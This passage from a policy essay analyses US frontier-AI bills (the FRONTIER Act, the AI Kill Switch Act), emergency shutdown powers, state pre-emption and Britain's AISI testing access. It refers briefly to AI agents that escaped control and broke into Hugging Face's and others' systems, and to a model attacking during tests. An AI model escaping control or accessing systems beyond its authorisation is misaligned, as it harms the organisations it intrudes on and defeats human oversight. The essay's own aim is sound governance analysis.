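The federal government briefly had its own reporting rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government obtain goods for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

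The Act itself did not change. Section 705 lets the president gather information, by subpoena if necessary, to administer the Act, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey defence industries. The president could use it in a new order to ask companies what their unreleased models can do. But anyone who refuses faces at most a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The power also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

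The Act's other main power lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth considered using the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits. A company can normally reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it didn't supply a Claude without those limits. Neither power clearly lets officials stop a company from releasing a model.

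### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would write a reporting rule into statute and put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of it. It uses California's computing threshold and adds duties as companies get bigger, measuring their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report by the time of release, report critical incidents |
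| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, report risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

A yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework. The licensed assessor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would judge whether the framework is good enough. It would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so executives could not soften it before the government saw it. Under the September accord, by contrast, auditors report to a committee of the company's board.

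The company would still choose its own licensed assessor, and might look for a lenient one. To prevent this, the bill would require the government to revoke an assessor's licence if models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But assessors would be immune from almost all lawsuits, so a careless one would risk little beyond losing its licence.

The incident rule is much broader than California's. It would cover any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not it hurt anyone, and any unauthorised access to the model's weights. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

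In the summer's incidents, the reporting deadline would have depended on when OpenAI first had good reason to believe it had lost control. If that was when it found the credentials on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, two days after its public announcement. If the monitoring alert of 27 June was enough, the report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", and OpenAI's on-call staff thought the June run could continue, so a company could reasonably say it had not yet understood what was happening.

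Anthropic's case is clearer. It had found its first three break-ins by 24 July, so officials would have heard by 27 July, three days before the public did. The earlier notice would have been useful, but it would not have prevented the break-ins, which were already over.

The bill would not give the government a model to test before release. A developer could publish its report on launch day, so officials might see it no earlier than the public. The quarterly reports on internal use come closest to an early warning because they would cover unreleased models.

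### Power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose the secretary issued a provisional order on 1 March 2028:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect. The secretary has to give a preliminary reason and state what would end the order |
| 4 March | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
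| 11 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order |
| 10 April | Deadline for the secretary's decision if the developer applied on the last day |
| 15 April | The order lapses unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one |
| 14 July | A final order issued on 15 April lapses unless the secretary renews it |

The developer could challenge the law itself as unconstitutional, but a court could not review the provisional order on ordinary grounds until the secretary had issued a final one. A model could therefore be off the market for 45 days before a judge considered whether the evidence justified the order. By comparison, the export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Even so, the developer would have much more protection than Anthropic had in June, including written reasons, a hearing and a time limit.

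A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, and people who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That should make improvised shutdowns harder, but officials could give a different reason. In its June letter, the Commerce Department cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get Anthropic's models, and a future secretary could argue that this is a separate ground for restriction. The clause would do even less about informal requests, because it would make an improper restriction unenforceable, and OpenAI already had no legal duty to comply with the request to delay GPT-5.6.

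The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Its secretary could order a model slowed or shut down after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would have to maintain the technical means to do this and preserve forensic records after an incident. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts the penalty at $20 million.

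Lieu's office argues that the government needed a clear shutdown power because the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. That is a fair criticism of current law. But the two bills conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would override any other shutdown power for imminent catastrophic risk unless the other law expressly referred to it. Congress would have to decide which department was in charge.

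Neither bill could recall an open-weight model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not most people who run a downloaded model independently.

### Progress in Congress and the fate of state laws

Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sponsor the FRONTIER Act (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little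 consensus in Congress that month and reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

Neither main bill appears to have become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in the next one. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, and the law firm WilmerHale's guide *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional investigations of AI companies. Investigations can force companies to hand over documents without a new law, but usually after something has gone wrong.

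Some narrower bills might attract less opposition. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, from late June, would require developers to report safety incidents (Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026)). A Senate bill would settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about frontier model risks (AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026)). Developers could then warn one another with less fear of a lawsuit.

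Members of Congress also disagree about whether a federal law should replace, or pre-empt, state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override several recent state measures, including a transparency bill that Illinois lawmakers had passed in May.

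Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption of state law. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but still let them protect children or apply general consumer law. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the rules.

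SB 53's main duties would probably end even if California argued that the law is not "new", because the bill would also stop states from enforcing such obligations. The bill does not delay pre-emption, but it would give developers up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and the government six months to set up incident reporting. Companies might therefore have fewer duties for a while than they have now. Congress could easily fix this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

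Trump tried to discourage state regulation with an executive order in December 2025, but such orders can't repeal state laws. A Senate bill from Brian Schatz and five other Democrats would cancel his order, according to Legisletter's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026). For now, SB 53 remains in force and New York's law is due to begin in January.

### Britain's access without a law

Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, although no law required Anthropic to provide it. AISI could offer developers practice networks, built by its specialists, to help them learn about their own models. Customers are also more likely to believe AISI's outside verdict on a model than the company's own. And because AISI is not a regulator, a developer can show it a worrying result without risking a fine.

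AISI published Mythos Preview's results but not working exploits or the solutions to its practice networks. Under its evaluation policy, first set out in 2024, it can withhold commercially or nationally sensitive information and keep some of its methods secret so that companies cannot prepare for them. AISI does not certify models as safe.

AISI might be too lenient with companies because it needs their permission. Its report on Mythos 5's attacks during its own tests in July suggests it hasn't been so far. But AISI can't compel a developer to provide a model, and the public might not hear about a refusal.

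### What other allies can see

Other allies have had less access, as far as the public record shows. OpenAI briefed the other Five Eyes governments, and some foreign organisations joined Project Glasswing. But a bank or power company that uses a model to check its own systems learns much less about the model's dangers than a government tester does.

The EU has the strongest legal powers but does not seem to have had anything like Britain's early access to Mythos. Its rules apply when a developer places a model on the European market, and it is debatable whether a limited release to a few partners counts. The Commission's power to evaluate a model also came into force too late for Mythos Preview's launch. The Commission could use that power on later models sold in Europe, but it would need testers as skilled as AISI's to learn as much.

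American export controls can deny allied governments, as well as foreign customers, access to AI models. Under the controls imposed in June, Anthropic would have needed a licence even to let the UK's AISI test Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Commerce Department could reimpose such controls by sending another letter.

The August framework may also restrict sharing. Conner raised this question in October, and nobody has answered it publicly. AISI's December results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra show that at least one ally can still test American models. But both models were already on sale by then, so the results do not show whether a company may share a model with the British government while the US government is still reviewing it.

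### Constitutional and legal objections

Companies could challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts generally let the government require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients, but are more suspicious of laws that make them publish opinions on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies explain publicly how they defined hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer could argue that an essay on catastrophic risk is closer to those explanations than to an ingredients list.

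One reply is that a developer chooses what goes into its framework and mostly reports facts about its own tests. Another is that the government can ask for confidential reports. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment firm objected to disclosing its holdings, and the federal appeals court in Washington treated a confidential filing to a regulator very differently from a public statement. A duty to tell the Commerce Department about a break-in within 72 hours should therefore be easier to defend than a duty to publish a risk assessment.

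A ban on releasing a model raises the harder, still unsettled question of whether model weights are speech, as computer code can be. If they are, requiring a licence to release a model could be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which judges rarely allow. Supporters of licensing can reply that the government is regulating what a model can do, such as take over a company's network, rather than speech.

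If weights count as speech, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could violate the First Amendment. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision by a judge and put the burden of proof on the censor. The bill puts the burden on the secretary at the hearing but could delay ordinary court review for 45 days. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days.

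Trade secrets are easier to deal with. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's data confidential and then discloses it. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they justified the redactions and gave the government an unredacted copy. The practical danger is theft, because the Commerce Department would hold detailed accounts of how several labs protect their models.

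The strongest objection to acting without a new law is that Congress has not clearly authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. A court could easily apply that holding to a licensing system built on export controls or the Defense Production Act. A modest reporting rule would be legally safer, and a new statute would largely remove the objection.

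### Four approaches

The best argument for a voluntary system is that companies may share more than a law could easily require, and might be less open if they feared penalties. Lawyers are already making companies more careful. The law firm WilmerHale advises them to think hard before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. But under a voluntary system, a company can stop cooperating when it has something embarrassing to hide, which is when officials most need the information.

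A law that required disclosure but not government approval would address that problem while giving officials little opportunity to favour one company or delay another's product. Large developers already produce most of the required documents, so complying should not cost them much. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would also make failing to report expensive, since a company could be fined up to $30 million for a report that was 30 days late. But fines cannot lead a company to report something it hasn't noticed, and anyone could have downloaded a dangerous open-weight model by the time officials read about it.

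Of the four approaches, only licensing would routinely let officials act before a release, which matters most for open-weight models. A proper licensing law could also be fairer than what happened in June, with a published standard, a deadline and an appeal to a judge. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed part of such a system. Their bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, but not necessarily to pass the tests.

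The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI. Developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, and could release it even after a bad result. The institute notes that the requirement's effectiveness would be limited by CAISI's capacity to test. It also suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier labs.

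A rough calculation supports that suggestion. If five labs each released four major models a year and each review took a team six weeks, the reviews would take 120 team-weeks, or about three teams working all year. A government could afford that, but the teams would have no time for minor updates, appeals or designing new tests. A licensing system would still not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its model weights.

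The former Trump adviser Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the government should regulate AI companies rather than individual models. They proposed selecting companies by their spending on AI research and development, because the computing power used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to what it can do. The government would examine how each company secures its weights, supervises its models and responds to warnings.

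The events of July make this approach look better. OpenAI attributed most of the Hugging Face break-in to a research model that it never intended to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered that model. The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this approach by basing its heaviest duties on a company's revenue and spending. But a company that spends little can still build a dangerous model, especially if it starts from someone else's open weights. Under a spending threshold, officials might not hear about that model until it was in use.
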